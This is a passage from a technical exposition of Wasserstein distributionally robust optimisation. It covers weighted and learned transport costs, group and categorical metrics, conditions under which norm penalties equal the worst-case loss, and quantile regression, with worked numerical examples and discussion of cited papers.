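The Mahalanobis norm √(ΔᵀΛΔ) covers all such weightings of the Euclidean norm. When Λ is diagonal, a one-unit change in feature j has norm √Λ_jj, so standardising is equivalent to setting Λ_jj = 1/s_j².

To find the penalty, rescale the features so that the adversary's unit ball becomes an ordinary Euclidean one. Let v_j = √Λ_jj Δ_j. The change in the score is then

w·Δ = Σ w_j Δ_j = Σ (w_j/√Λ_jj) v_j,

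and the budget limits the Euclidean length of v. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the largest change for a budget of 1 is

√(Σ w_j²/Λ_jj).

For any positive definite Λ, the same substitution with the matrix square root, v = Λ^(1/2)Δ, gives a dual norm of √(wᵀΛ⁻¹w). The adversary's best move is in the direction Λ⁻¹w. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this dual norm to extend the square-root formula for squared loss. With exact outputs and an order-2 ball, robust training minimises

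√MSE + ρ√(wᵀΛ⁻¹w).

Because Λ appears inverted, a direction that is cheap to move in carries a heavy penalty. For example, let Λ_11 = 4 and Λ_22 = 0.25. A budget of 1 moves the first feature by 0.5 or the second by 2. If the two features are always equal in the training sample, all of the following weights make the same predictions on it:

| Weights | Euclidean penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
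| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| (0.94, 0.06) | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The weights in the last row give the smallest weighted penalty of any weights that sum to 1. When features are interchangeable, the best weights are proportional to Λ_jj. The ratio here is 16 to 1, so the model relies almost entirely on the feature that is harder to change under the ground metric.

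Multiplying Λ by 4 doubles every distance, which has the same effect as halving ρ. Once a modeller tunes ρ, only the relative weights in Λ matter.

### Errors that move together

A diagonal Λ prices each feature separately, so it cannot represent errors with a common cause. Suppose two thermometers stand in the same room and both read too high when the sun shines on them. The modeller could choose

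Λ = [ 2.125, −1.875 ; −1.875, 2.125 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Raising both readings by 1 then costs √0.5 ≈ 0.71, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 costs √8 ≈ 2.83. The penalties are the other way round. A model with weights (1, 1) has a penalty of 2.83, and a model with weights (1, −1), which uses the difference between the readings, has a penalty of only 0.71. Any diagonal Λ would penalise the two models equally.

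If Λ is the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, the penalty √(wᵀΛ⁻¹w) is the standard deviation of the score w·x over the data. This choice of Λ is the full-matrix version of standardising and has the same weakness, since the covariance of the features across people need not resemble the covariance of the errors in those features.

In some problems, a Wasserstein ball affects the solution only when the metric is weighted. *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) gives an example from principal component analysis, which summarises data by projecting them onto a few directions. With a Euclidean transport cost, the robust problem ranks possible projections in the same order as the ordinary method. A weighted cost can change this order because it amplifies the directions in which the transport cost is low.

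### Groups of features

Sometimes several features describe one thing. For example, a model may represent a borrower's region by four dummy variables, each equal to 1 for one region and 0 otherwise. Blanchet and Kang (2017) point out in *Distributionally Robust Groupwise Regularization Estimator* that the Lasso may keep some of these variables and drop others, which makes the model hard to interpret. The group Lasso keeps or drops them together.

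Blanchet and Kang derive the group Lasso's penalty from a ground metric. Divide the features into groups, and let g be the number of features in group G. The distance between two inputs is the largest value, over all groups, of

‖Δ(G)‖₂ / √g,

where Δ(G) contains the changes to the features in G. This is the root mean square of the changes in that group. With a budget of 1, the adversary can move each group by a Euclidean length of √g, which changes the score by up to √g‖w(G)‖₂. Moving one group uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the amounts add up to a penalty of

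Σ over groups of √g ‖w(G)‖₂.

For the four region variables, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have a group penalty of 2, but their l1 penalties are 1 and 2 respectively. Using only one region variable therefore lowers the l1 penalty but not the group penalty. Within a group, the Euclidean norm leaves few weights at exactly zero, so the group's variables tend to enter the model together.

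Blanchet and Kang's general result replaces the √g factors with weights α and the two norms with l_q and l_t norms. The ground metric takes the l_q norm within each group, divides it by that group's α, and combines the groups with the l_t norm. The penalty takes the dual l_p norm within each group, multiplies it by α, and combines the groups with the dual of the l_t norm. Blanchet and Kang prove this for squared loss with an order-2 ball and for logistic loss with an order-1 ball, with exact outputs in both cases.

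*Robust Grouped Variable Selection Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) explains the group Lasso in a similar way for regression and classification, and shows that strongly correlated features in the same group receive similar weights. In experiments on synthetic data and surgery records, it reports better predictions than alternative methods when the data contained outliers.

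### Categories that cannot change gradually

The group metric still lets the adversary set a region variable to 0.3 or 50. Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, rule this out by restricting each categorical feature to its possible values. Their ground metric is

‖x − x'‖ + (number of categorical features that differ)^(1/a) + κ if the labels differ,

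where x now contains only the numerical features and a is a positive number. With a = 1, changing two categories costs twice as much as changing one.

They use a single feature, which is either −1 or +1 and has a true weight of 1, to show the danger of treating categories as numbers. One model uses the restricted metric, and the other uses half the absolute difference, which gives the same distance between −1 and +1 but allows any value. With 250 samples, the second model's worst-case distribution puts a small probability on a value of 15,312. Training against this impossible input shrinks the model's weight too far. Over 2,000 runs, the true weight lay outside the range from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the second model's estimates at every sample size. Both models used the same radius, and cross-validation might reduce the bias by choosing a smaller one.

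Restricting the categories also changes the form of the problem. Selvi and colleagues prove that no penalty on the weights alone can reproduce it, even when labels are exact. Intuitively, a category allows only one step, so the damage from changing it depends on the sample's starting margin. If the change lowers the margin by 2, the logistic loss rises by 0.11 when the margin starts at 4 and by 1.43 when it starts at 0. With a numerical feature, an adversary can always push a sample out to where the loss is steepest, so the starting margin stops mattering.

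The number of possible inputs doubles with each binary feature, but the most harmful input can be found without checking them all. Because the distance depends only on how many categorical features change, one can find the most harmful change to each feature, sort the features by harm, and try changing the worst one, the worst two and so on. Selvi and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that starts with a few possible inputs per sample and adds the most harmful ones until none of those is missing.

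They tested it on 14 standard datasets that contain only categorical features, with 100 random splits of each. One of their four variants had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 12 datasets, but picking the best of four after seeing the results overstates the method's performance. To isolate the effect of the metric, we can compare their basic version with the Wasserstein method that treats categories as numbers, with κ set to the number of features in both. The restricted metric did better on 12 of the 14 datasets, mostly by less than one percentage point, but much worse on a dataset of hearing disorders, with an error of 14.4 per cent against 7.5.

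### Learning prices from similar and dissimilar pairs

In all these cases, the modeller chooses the weights. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues instead estimate Λ from the training data using metric learning, a set of methods for finding a distance under which similar examples are close together. Their procedure for classification has four steps.

1. Standardise the features and sort pairs of training samples into two sets. A pair is similar if the two inputs are near neighbours and have the same label. It is dissimilar if the labels differ.
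2. Find the Λ that minimises the sum of squared distances (x_i − x_j)ᵀΛ(x_i − x_j) over similar pairs, while keeping the same sum over dissimilar pairs at 1 or more. The constraint rules out Λ = 0.
3. Use (x − x')ᵀΛ(x − x') as the transport cost between inputs and make label changes infinitely expensive.
4. Train the classifier against the worst distribution in the resulting ball, choosing the radius by five-fold cross-validation.

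Consider two samples labelled +1, at (1.2, 1) and (0.8, −1), and two labelled −1, at (−0.8, 1) and (−1.2, −1). The first feature separates the classes and the second does not. Suppose all four count as neighbours and Λ is diagonal. Adding up the squared differences gives the problem

minimise 0.32Λ_11 + 8Λ_22 subject to 16.32Λ_11 + 8Λ_22 ≥ 1.

Separating the classes with the first feature adds about 0.02 to the objective, while using the second adds 1. The first feature therefore gets a large weight in the ground metric and the second a small one. A small weight in the metric means a heavy penalty in training, so the classifier learns to ignore the second feature. Blanchet and colleagues connect this to adaptive ridge regression, which penalises features with little explanatory power more heavily.

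The solution of the example sets Λ_22 to zero. Both sums are linear in Λ, so the problem as written always has a solution in which Λ gives weight to only one direction, even when Λ need not be diagonal. Moves in every other direction would then have zero transport cost, and the classifier could use only a single combination of features. The formula for the penalty assumes that Λ is positive definite, so a modeller needs to spread the weight over more directions, for example by adding a regularisation term to the second step.

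The paper's logistic formula has a smaller inconsistency. The stated transport cost is squared distance, but the proof of the penalty δ√(wᵀΛ⁻¹w) uses unsquared distance. The formula is right for an order-1 ball. The squared cost gives an order-2 ball, for which logistic loss no longer yields exactly this penalty.

### Results with small training sets

Blanchet and colleagues compared the learned metric with ordinary logistic regression and with l1-regularised logistic regression. They drew 200 random splits of each dataset and kept the training sets small. The text mentions five datasets, but the table of results has six. Here are the test results for the linear version of their method:

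| Dataset | Features | Training samples | Loss, l1 | Loss, learned | Accuracy, l1 | Accuracy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 40 | 0.428 | 0.126 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| BN | 4 | 20 | 0.340 | 0.275 | 0.930 | 0.919 |
| QSAR | 30 | 80 | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.646 | 0.733 |
| Magic | 10 | 30 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.665 | 0.727 |
| MB | 20 | 30 | 0.910 | 0.613 | 0.717 | 0.714 |
| SB | 56 | 150 | 0.588 | 0.333 | 0.811 | 0.887 |

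The learned metric has a lower test loss on all six datasets. Its accuracy is higher on four and slightly lower on BN and MB, so the paper's claim of consistently superior performance holds for loss but not for accuracy. A second version, which learns the metric after adding quadratic transformations of the features, performs similarly, with accuracies of 0.931 on BN and 0.716 on MB.

The l1 baseline looks weak, because its logistic loss on QSAR and MB is higher than log 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss of a classifier that gives both labels a probability of one half on every sample. A strong enough penalty would have brought the l1 model's weights close to zero and its loss close to 0.693, so cross-validation on these tiny samples seems to have chosen penalties that were too small. On QSAR, the l1 model is also less accurate than logistic regression with no penalty, which has an accuracy of 0.701.

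The comparison also lacks an l2 baseline. The learned metric produces a weighted Euclidean penalty, which differs from the l1 penalty in both shape and weights. Without results for an unweighted Euclidean penalty, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from learning Λ. The breast cancer data, for instance, might suit a model that spreads its weights across the features.

### Allowing for wrong pairs

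Labels and nearest neighbours are unreliable guides to similarity, especially with 20 or 30 samples. In *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) therefore add a second adversary that acts while Λ is being learned. The modeller assumes that only a share α of the pairs are correctly classified as similar or dissimilar, without knowing which. For any Λ, the adversary keeps the share α of similar pairs that are farthest apart and the share α of dissimilar pairs that are closest together. The algorithm alternates between choosing these pairs and finding the best Λ for them.

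This guards against the worst possible selection of pairs but does not remove mislabelled ones. Two samples wrongly marked as similar are likely to be far apart, so the adversary will tend to keep them.

With α at 90 per cent, the average test loss was equal to or lower than the original method's on all six datasets, though the largest improvement was only from 0.275 to 0.259. The clearer benefit was that the standard deviation of the test loss across splits fell on every dataset, for example from 0.034 to 0.023 on the breast cancer data. With α at 50 per cent, the standard deviations fell further, but the average loss was slightly higher than the original method's on every dataset. Blanchet and colleagues describe this as shrinking towards the l1 baseline, but the shift is small. On the breast cancer data, the loss rose from 0.126 to 0.132, while the l1 model's loss was 0.428.

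They also learned Λ from triplets, each of which specifies that one sample should be closer to a second than to a third. With α at 90 per cent, the robust version's results again varied less from split to split on most datasets.

### Learning the transport cost from the decision problem

Learning Λ from pairs does not take into account the model that will use it. Newer methods choose the transport cost based on the robust solution it produces. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model against the worst distribution in the ball for a given transport cost. The outer problem is to adjust the transport cost, for example through the entries of a Mahalanobis matrix, to minimise that worst-case expected loss.

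Without a constraint, the outer problem would make the distances between points so large that the ball shrank to the training sample. Ohnemus and colleagues therefore require the ball to contain the true distribution with a set probability, such as 95 per cent. The true distribution is unknown, so they estimate this probability by resampling the training data with replacement and counting how often the resampled distribution lies within the ball's radius of the original.

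The two requirements together determine the transport costs. Lowering the cost of harmless moves reduces the total transport cost between the sample and the true distribution, which leaves room to raise the cost of harmful moves without losing coverage. The adversary then has plenty of freedom to change things that hardly affect the loss. Ohnemus and colleagues use gradients of the inner solution to improve the transport cost step by step. They prove that under mild conditions the procedure approaches a critical point, which need not be the best cost overall.

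This makes sense as a defence against sampling error, because the coverage requirement limits the method's ability to rule out harmful distributions. But resampling the training data cannot show how a sensor might fail next year or what an attacker might do, and the learned metric will assign large distances to exactly the changes that would do the most damage.

*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach to controlling a system over time, tuning Λ on the performance of the resulting controller. It keeps a finite-sample guarantee by relating the weighted distance to the ordinary Wasserstein distance. For a Mahalanobis norm, the weighted length is at most √λ_max times the Euclidean length, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Λ. So if a Euclidean ball of radius ρ contains the true distribution, the weighted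 ball of radius ρ√λ_max does too. This radius can be much larger than necessary when the eigenvalues of Λ are very uneven.

The transport cost can also vary from one decision to the next. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a model predicts a set of scenarios and their probabilities from the current context, and these replace the training sample as the centre of the ball. The transport cost and the radius are learned functions of the same context. A grid operator, for example, could allow for larger errors in wind power forecasts on a stormy day than on a calm one.

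Another source of information is models trained elsewhere. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) builds transport costs from the coefficients of earlier models, including models from several sites. To see how a cost can carry such knowledge, suppose that an earlier model has weights θ and that any move which changes its score θ·x is infinitely expensive. The adversary can then move inputs only at right angles to θ, and with a Euclidean norm the penalty is the smallest value of

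‖w − cθ‖₂ over all numbers c.

If θ = (1, 1), the weights (3, 3) have no penalty and (3, 1) have a penalty of about 1.41. Training shrinks the new model towards a multiple of the old one instead of towards zero. With models from several sites, the penalty becomes the distance from w to the nearest combination of their weight vectors.

This approach learns from what the earlier models relied on, so it inherits their mistakes. It also does not learn how the data change between sites. A modeller with inputs from several hospitals could instead choose a metric that assigns small distances to shifts in the directions in which the hospitals' averages differ. Training would then discourage the model from relying on those directions.

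### Three grounds for setting the weights

A modeller can base prices on known measurement error, on what an attacker is able to change, or on predictive performance.

Measurement error is the easiest to quantify. If repeated readings show that feature j has an error with standard deviation σ_j, setting Λ_jj = 1/σ_j² makes one standard deviation of error the same distance for every feature. When the errors are correlated, Λ can be the inverse of their covariance matrix, and the penalty is then the standard deviation of the error in the score. If the modeller knows only bounds on the errors, a weighted infinity norm is more natural. Xu and co-authors linked such bounds to the Lasso, and Chen and Paschalidis note that the link also holds when each feature has its own bound c_j, which makes the penalty Σ c_j|w_j|.

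A ground metric that models an attacker should weight each feature by the effort needed to change it. Adding a word to an email takes almost no effort, whereas acquiring a new mail server with a clean history takes much more. Metric learning instead sets weights to improve predictive performance, which calls for high weights on informative features and low weights on uninformative ones.

These grounds can conflict for the same feature. Suppose a spam filter uses the number of times an email contains "free" and a reputation score for the sending server. The word count is almost free of error, but the reputation score comes from patchy logs. Spammers can delete "free" in seconds but can do little about the score. In the training data, the word separates spam from legitimate mail better than the score does. The table gives illustrative allowances. A feature's allowance is how far a budget of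 1 moves it, and also the penalty per unit of the model's weight on it when the model uses that feature alone.

| Ground | Allowance for "free" | Allowance for reputation | Feature with the lighter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.1 | 1 | "free" |
| Attacker's abilities | 3 | 0.1 | Reputation |
| Predictive performance | 0.5 | 2 | "free" |

A filter trained with the first or third set of ground-metric weights will rely on the word that spammers can most easily remove. Testing it on randomly held-out emails would not reveal this problem, because the spam among them was written before spammers adapted to the filter. Blanchet and colleagues use random splits of this kind in their experiments, so their results support using the learned metric to predict from few samples, but not to defend against an attack.

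The first two grounds do not account for overfitting. If a feature is measured exactly, or if no attacker can change it, the metric should assign infinite distance to any change in it, which leaves the feature's coefficient unpenalised. The model can then overfit that feature as freely as it could with average-loss training. A modeller with a small sample may want to penalise the coefficient for purely statistical reasons, even though nobody expects the feature to change.

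When both errors and attacks are possible, the modeller can give the adversary an allowance for each. If every perturbation can be the sum of an error from one unit ball and an attack from another, the two dual norms add. In the spam example, the penalty per unit of weight becomes 3.1 for "free" and 1.1 for reputation, so the filter relies more on reputation. The attack allowance for "free" is so large that it dominates the result, and counting the word precisely does not offset it.

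## When the penalty equals the worst case exactly

For a linear model, the norm penalty is an upper limit on how much the adversary can raise the loss. The adversary can reach this limit, or get arbitrarily close to it, under three conditions:

- The data have room to move as far as the adversary needs.
- The growth of the loss fits the order r of the ball. Typically, the loss is the r-th power of a function that grows at most linearly.
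- The loss has its steepest slope somewhere the adversary can send data, or approaches that slope as the data move further out.

If the loss grows too fast for the order of the Wasserstein distance, as squared loss does at order 1, the worst case is infinite. Otherwise, when the penalty and the worst case differ, the penalty is usually too large, so training is more cautious than the Wasserstein ball requires.

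### Data with a limited range

Suppose an image has two pixels with intensities between 0 and 1. Its values are (0.2, 1), its label is +1 and the model has weights (3, −1). The score is −0.4, so the hinge loss is 1.4. Under the infinity norm, the penalty is 4ρ. To raise the loss by that much, the adversary must darken the first pixel and brighten the second. But the second pixel is already white, and the first can darken by at most 0.2.

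| Radius | Average loss plus penalty | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give an exact convex programme for such cases. For the hinge loss with exact labels and pixels between 0 and 1, it is

minimise λρ + (1/n) Σ s_i over w, λ, s_i, u_i and v_i

subject to, for every sample i,

1 − y_i w·x_i + u_i·(1 − x_i) + v_i·x_i ≤ s_i,
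‖y_i w + u_i − v_i‖_* ≤ λ,
s_i ≥ 0, u_i ≥ 0, v_i ≥ 0.

In the product with u_i, 1 is a vector of ones. The vectors u_i and v_i have one entry per pixel, and they cancel parts of the weight vector to make λ smaller. Cancelling a unit of weight adds to s_i the distance the pixel can still move in the harmful direction. In the example, the second pixel cannot get any brighter, so cancelling its weight adds nothing to s_i and λ falls from 4 to 3. Cancelling a unit of the first pixel's weight adds 0.2 to the loss and subtracts ρ from the penalty, so it is worthwhile only when ρ exceeds 0.2. These are the values in the last column of the table.

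Setting every u_i and v_i to zero gives the ordinary norm penalty, so that penalty is still a valid upper limit. The exact version is much larger, because u and v add 784,000 variables for 500 images of 784 pixels.

The same approach works for any closed convex set of inputs and any convex loss made of finitely many linear pieces, because the adversary's problem splits into one easy maximisation per piece. The logistic loss does not split this way. For logistic regression on bounded data, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the problem as intractable, but cite a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra that can handle it.

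### Slopes measured from the training points

The Lipschitz modulus is the steepest slope between any two points, but the adversary can only start from the training sample. Chu and colleagues therefore use a weaker property. They write the loss as ψ^r, where ψ is non-negative if r is above 1, and require a number L such that

|ψ(z') − ψ(z_i)| ≤ L · d(z', z_i)

for every training point z_i and every point z' that the data may take. The worst-case expected loss is then at most

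( (average loss)^(1/r) + Lρ )^r.

This limit is exact if, from every training point, the adversary can reach a point where ψ is higher by almost L times the distance. That point also has to be at a suitable distance:

- At order 1, any finite distance D of at least ρ will do, because the adversary can send a share ρ/D of the sample's mass there.
- At a higher order, the distance has to be ρψ(z_i) divided by (average loss)^(1/r). For squared loss, this is the distance ρ|e_i|/√MSE from the earlier derivation. If the average loss is zero, any finite distance of at least ρ will do.

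One of their examples is a loss that is 0 for scores below −1, rises linearly to 1 at a score of 1, and stays there. Let ‖w‖_* = 1, and let the only training sample have a score of −3. The adversary gains the most loss per unit of distance by moving mass to a score of 1, which adds 1 over a distance of 4. So L is ¼, and the worst case at order 1 is ρ/4 up to a radius of 4. The Lipschitz modulus is the steepest slope of the loss, ½, and would give ρ/2. Beyond a radius of 4, the formula fails because the loss is already at its maximum of 1.

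If the sample has a score of 0 instead, L is ½ and the formula holds up to a radius of 1. If the training set contains both samples, no single L describes them. Chu and colleagues show that the rise in expected loss then lies between ρ times the average of the samples' slopes and ρ times the largest, here between 0.375ρ and 0.5ρ. At a radius of 0.5, the adversary moves only the sample at 0, and the rise equals the upper bound. At a radius of 1, it can gain no more by moving that sample further and uses half its budget on the other, so the rise equals the lower bound.

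The equality can still hold when the data have a limited range. Chu and colleagues also consider the loss t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t), with t = wx and both w and x between 0 and 1. This loss becomes infinitely steep as t approaches 0, so it has no finite Lipschitz modulus. But the straight line between the loss at a training point and the loss at 0 has a finite slope. For a single training point x of at most ½, the formula with that slope in place of the modulus is exact at every radius below x.

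### Which losses work for every dataset

When the order is too high for the loss, the penalty can exceed the worst-case increase in expected loss. Take the hinge loss and one sample with a margin of 3, and let ‖w‖_* = 1 and ρ = 0.1. At order 1, the adversary can raise the expected loss by almost 0.1 by moving a tiny share of the mass very far. At order 2, it can move a share of at most 0.01/t² a distance t. The loss on that share rises by t − 2, because it stays at zero for the first 2 units, until the margin falls to 1. The best distance for the adversary is 4, which raises the expected loss by 0.00125, so the penalty of 0.1 is 80 times too large.

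If the margin had been below 1, moving the whole sample by 0.1 would have raised the loss by exactly 0.1. So at order 2, the formula is exact for some samples but not others. Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, ask which functions of the data give an exact answer for every data distribution and radius.

Huang and colleagues start from the reduction that Wu and colleagues proved for linear scores, which replaces a ball over many features with a ball over a single number. For a function f, the reduction is exact if the worst case over the original ball equals the worst case over a one-dimensional ball around the distribution of f. A modeller might want to bound the expected loss, or another quantity such as the 95th percentile of losses or the average of the worst 5 per cent. Huang and colleagues call all of these risk measures.

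The reduction is exact for every risk measure that never falls when losses rise if and only if, from every point and for every t, some move of length t raises f by exactly ct, where c is a fixed constant. A convex f has this property only if it is a maximum of affine functions whose gradients all have the same dual norm. One example is the absolute error, which is the larger of w·x − y and y − w·x. The condition on f is no weaker even if the modeller cares about only one percentile.

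The results for exact penalties on convex functions follow the same pattern:

| Worst case | Order | Convex functions for which it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Average of f plus a multiple of ρ | Above 1 | Maxima of linear functions with equal dual norms |
| (Average of f^r)^(1/r) plus a multiple of ρ | r above 1 | The same maxima, with negative values replaced by zero |
| Average of f plus a multiple of ρ | 1 | All with a finite Lipschitz modulus |

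The hinge loss fails the test in the first row because one of its two pieces is flat, with a dual norm of zero. It passes the test in the second row, so the squared hinge loss has an exact formula at order 2. The conditions are much weaker at order 1, as the last row shows, because the adversary can send a vanishing share of the mass to infinity and so needs the steepest slope in only one direction.

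The condition for equality is stricter in classification, because the adversary has to lower the scores of samples labelled +1 and raise those of samples labelled −1. The score must therefore be able to rise and fall equally steeply from every point. Huang and colleagues prove that only linear classifiers meet this condition under an l_q ground norm with q strictly between 1 and infinity. Some nonlinear classifiers, such as x₁ + sin x₂, also meet it under the l1 norm, because the adversary can always move x₁ alone.

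These are conditions for equality on all datasets. A loss that fails them may still have an exact penalty on a particular sample, as the hinge loss does at order 2 when every margin is at most 1. The conditions of Chu and colleagues are better suited to checking one sample and one radius.

### Quantile regression and the intercept

The pinball loss for the 90 per cent quantile has slopes of 0.9 and 0.1, so its two pieces have unequal dual norms. At orders above 1, its worst case is not the average loss plus a multiple of ρ. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) shows that a penalty still appears once the modeller also optimises the intercept, the constant the model adds to every prediction.

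Order infinity is the easiest case to follow. Let a = ρ‖(w, −1)‖_*, where a joint norm measures changes to inputs and outputs, and let u be the output minus the prediction. The adversary can shift u by up to a in either direction. For the quantile at level τ, the worst loss on a sample is the larger of

τ(u + a) and (1 − τ)(a − u).

These are the two sides of a pinball curve. They meet at u = −(2τ − 1)a, at a height of 2τ(1 − τ)a. The adversary has therefore moved the original curve sideways by (2τ − 1)a and up by 2τ(1 − τ)a. Raising the intercept by (2τ − 1)a undoes the sideways shift, leaving the upward shift as the penalty.

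At other finite orders above 1, the penalty is a times

( τ^k(1 − τ) + τ(1 − τ)^k )^(1/k), where 1/r + 1/k = 1.

For the 90 per cent quantile:

| Order | Penalty | Increase in the intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9a | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3a | 1.33a |
| Infinity | 0.18a | 0.8a |

For the median, the penalty is 0.5a at every order and the intercept does not change, which agrees with the earlier result for the absolute error.

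A modeller who uses ordinary regularised quantile regression can get the same weights as the robust problem by matching the size of the penalty, but will miss the change in the intercept. Zhang and colleagues note that estimates of very high quantiles from a sample tend to be too low. The upward correction to the intercept therefore helps on new data as long as the radius is small, and their numerical experiments are consistent with this.

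They also prove that, for orders above 1, the pinball loss used in quantile regression is, up to shifts and rescaling, the only convex loss for which optimising the intercept always leaves the average loss plus a fixed multiple of the radius.

### Transport costs that are not metrics

Although no norm fits the attacker who can only add keywords to a PDF, a transport cost that is not a metric can. Let the cost of changing a malicious file be the number of keywords added, and give removals, label flips and changes to legitimate files an infinite cost. Adding a keyword with weight w_j changes the score by w_j, so the attacker uses the keyword with the most negative weight. With the hinge loss, an order-1 ball and no limit on the number of keywords, the worst-case expected loss is

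average loss + ρ · max(0, −min_j w_j).

Positive weights carry no penalty.

This formula is exact, but transport costs that are not metrics often give only an upper bound on the worst case. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) studies transport costs that are zero only when the data point does not move. It shows that, under regularity conditions, the worst case is at most the expected loss plus several terms that penalise the derivatives of the loss, including higher-order ones.

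The order-2 result for squared loss is a familiar sum of this kind:

MSE + 2ρ‖w‖_p√MSE + ρ²‖w‖_p².

The middle term is ρ times the root mean square of the loss's slope at the training points. The last term is ρ²/2 times the loss's second derivative in the worst direction. Here the sum equals the worst case, because a squared loss has zero derivatives beyond the second and the adversary can use the most harmful direction throughout. For a general loss and transport cost, training with such terms protects against the whole ball, but the penalty may be larger than that protection requires.

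The transport cost that turns ridge regression into an exact worst case puts a point and its mirror image at distance zero, so it falls outside the setting of Shafiee and colleagues. The conditions of Chu and colleagues cover it because they don't require distinct points to be a positive distance apart.

Shafiee and colleagues also give a finite convex programme that computes the worst case without a penalty formula. The programme requires a convex transport cost, a convex set of possible data points, and a loss that is the maximum of finitely many functions, each concave in the data. The programme for bounded pixels is one example.

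### Perturbing the training samples directly

The older robust methods perturb the training samples, so each sample must move as a whole. This restriction makes no difference for squared loss, as the comparison with El Ghaoui and Lebret's data-table adversary and with the Lasso result of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed, but it can matter a great deal at order 1.

Suppose two samples each have a margin of 3, with ‖w‖_* = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so the total distance available is 2ρ = 1. An adversary who has to move samples whole can lower one margin to 2 at most, so the hinge loss stays at zero. The Wasserstein adversary can split off a small share of a sample and send it far away, which raises the expected loss by almost 0.5.

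Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed in 2009 that a support vector machine with a norm penalty solves a robust problem in which the samples share one budget. Their theorem needs training data that are not separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training label right. Every model then has at least one sample with a margin of zero or less, where the hinge loss is already at its steepest. The adversary can spend the whole budget nρ on that sample, and the average loss rises by

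(1/n) · nρ · ‖w‖_* = ρ‖w‖_*,

just as it does over the Wasserstein ball.

For regression, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues require what they call minimal dispersion: every w must leave at least one sample where the loss is differentiable and has its steepest slope. What this means in practice depends on the loss:

- For the insensitive loss, no model may fit every sample to within the tolerance.
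- For the Huber loss, every model must leave at least one error larger than the threshold.
- For quantile regression other than the median, the condition fails if the model has an intercept, because an extreme intercept puts every error on the flatter side of the loss.

When there are more features than samples, some model can usually fit all the data exactly, so the condition fails for the insensitive and Huber losses too.

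The Wasserstein worst case is easier to compute than the sample-wise one. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues know of no general efficient method for computing the sample-wise worst case when the dispersion condition fails and the loss is not piecewise linear. Allowing the adversary to split samples makes the problem convex and tractable. They take this as a reason to prefer the Wasserstein version, though its tractability comes from allowing perturbations that no dataset of n records could show.

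### One penalty, many sets of perturbations

Under these equivalences, different sets of perturbations can produce the same penalty. The Lasso penalty, for example, can come from an infinity-norm ball around the data distribution or from separate limits on the changes to each feature.

Even for a single input, different sets of allowed changes can have the same effect on a linear model. An l1 budget of 0.4 lets the adversary divide a total change of 0.4 among the features. A stricter rule that allows a change of up to 0.4 in only one feature gives the same penalty, 0.4‖w‖_∞, because changing one feature is already the best use of the l1 budget. The worst-case losses under the two rules can differ when the data have limits. Consider an image with two pixels at (0.2, 0.5), a label of +1 and weights of (3, −1), so that the hinge loss is 0.9. Without limits, either adversary can raise the loss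 to 2.1. If pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, the first adversary can darken the first pixel by 0.2 and brighten the second by 0.2, for a loss of 1.7. The second adversary can change only one pixel, and its best option is to darken the first by 0.2, for a loss of 1.5.

The differences can be much larger than this. Consider a regression with absolute error, exact outputs and a penalty of 0.1‖w‖₁. Two very different accounts of the data lead to this penalty:

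- Every feature of every record may be wrong by up to 0.1.
- One record in 10,000 may be wrong by 1,000 in every feature, and the rest are exact.

In the first case, the adversary pushes every prediction error away from zero by 0.1‖w‖₁. In the second, it pushes one error in 10,000 away from zero by 1,000‖w‖₁. If the training set has fewer than 10,000 samples, the adversary moves only part of one sample's probability weight. The average loss rises by the same amount in both cases, although the two adversaries have no perturbation in common.

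A model trained with this penalty has the same limit on its expected loss in both cases, so a modeller can use the penalty without knowing which account is right. But its use is not evidence that the modeller expected small errors, or gross ones. If every feature must stay between 0 and 1, an error of 1,000 is impossible and the second adversary can do nothing, while the first can still change most readings by 0.1. An exact programme for bounded data therefore requires the modeller to decide which errors the ball should contain, a decision the norm penalty let them avoid.

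## Neural networks and other nonlinear models

A given change of input changes a linear model's score by the same amount everywhere, so a single number, ‖w‖_p, determines how much the adversary can change the score. A neural network's response also depends on the starting input, so if the ball is small, the gradient of the loss at each training point is used in place of w. For larger balls, the modeller must use upper bounds, which are often loose, or search for harmful perturbations, which may miss the worst one.

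### The small-radius expansion

Let the outputs be exact, and let g_i be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at sample i. A short move of length t in the most harmful direction raises that sample's loss by about g_i t. The adversary therefore looks for the distances t_i that maximise

average of g_i t_i, subject to average of t_i^r ≤ ρ^r.

Hölder's inequality, applied across samples this time instead of features, gives the answer:

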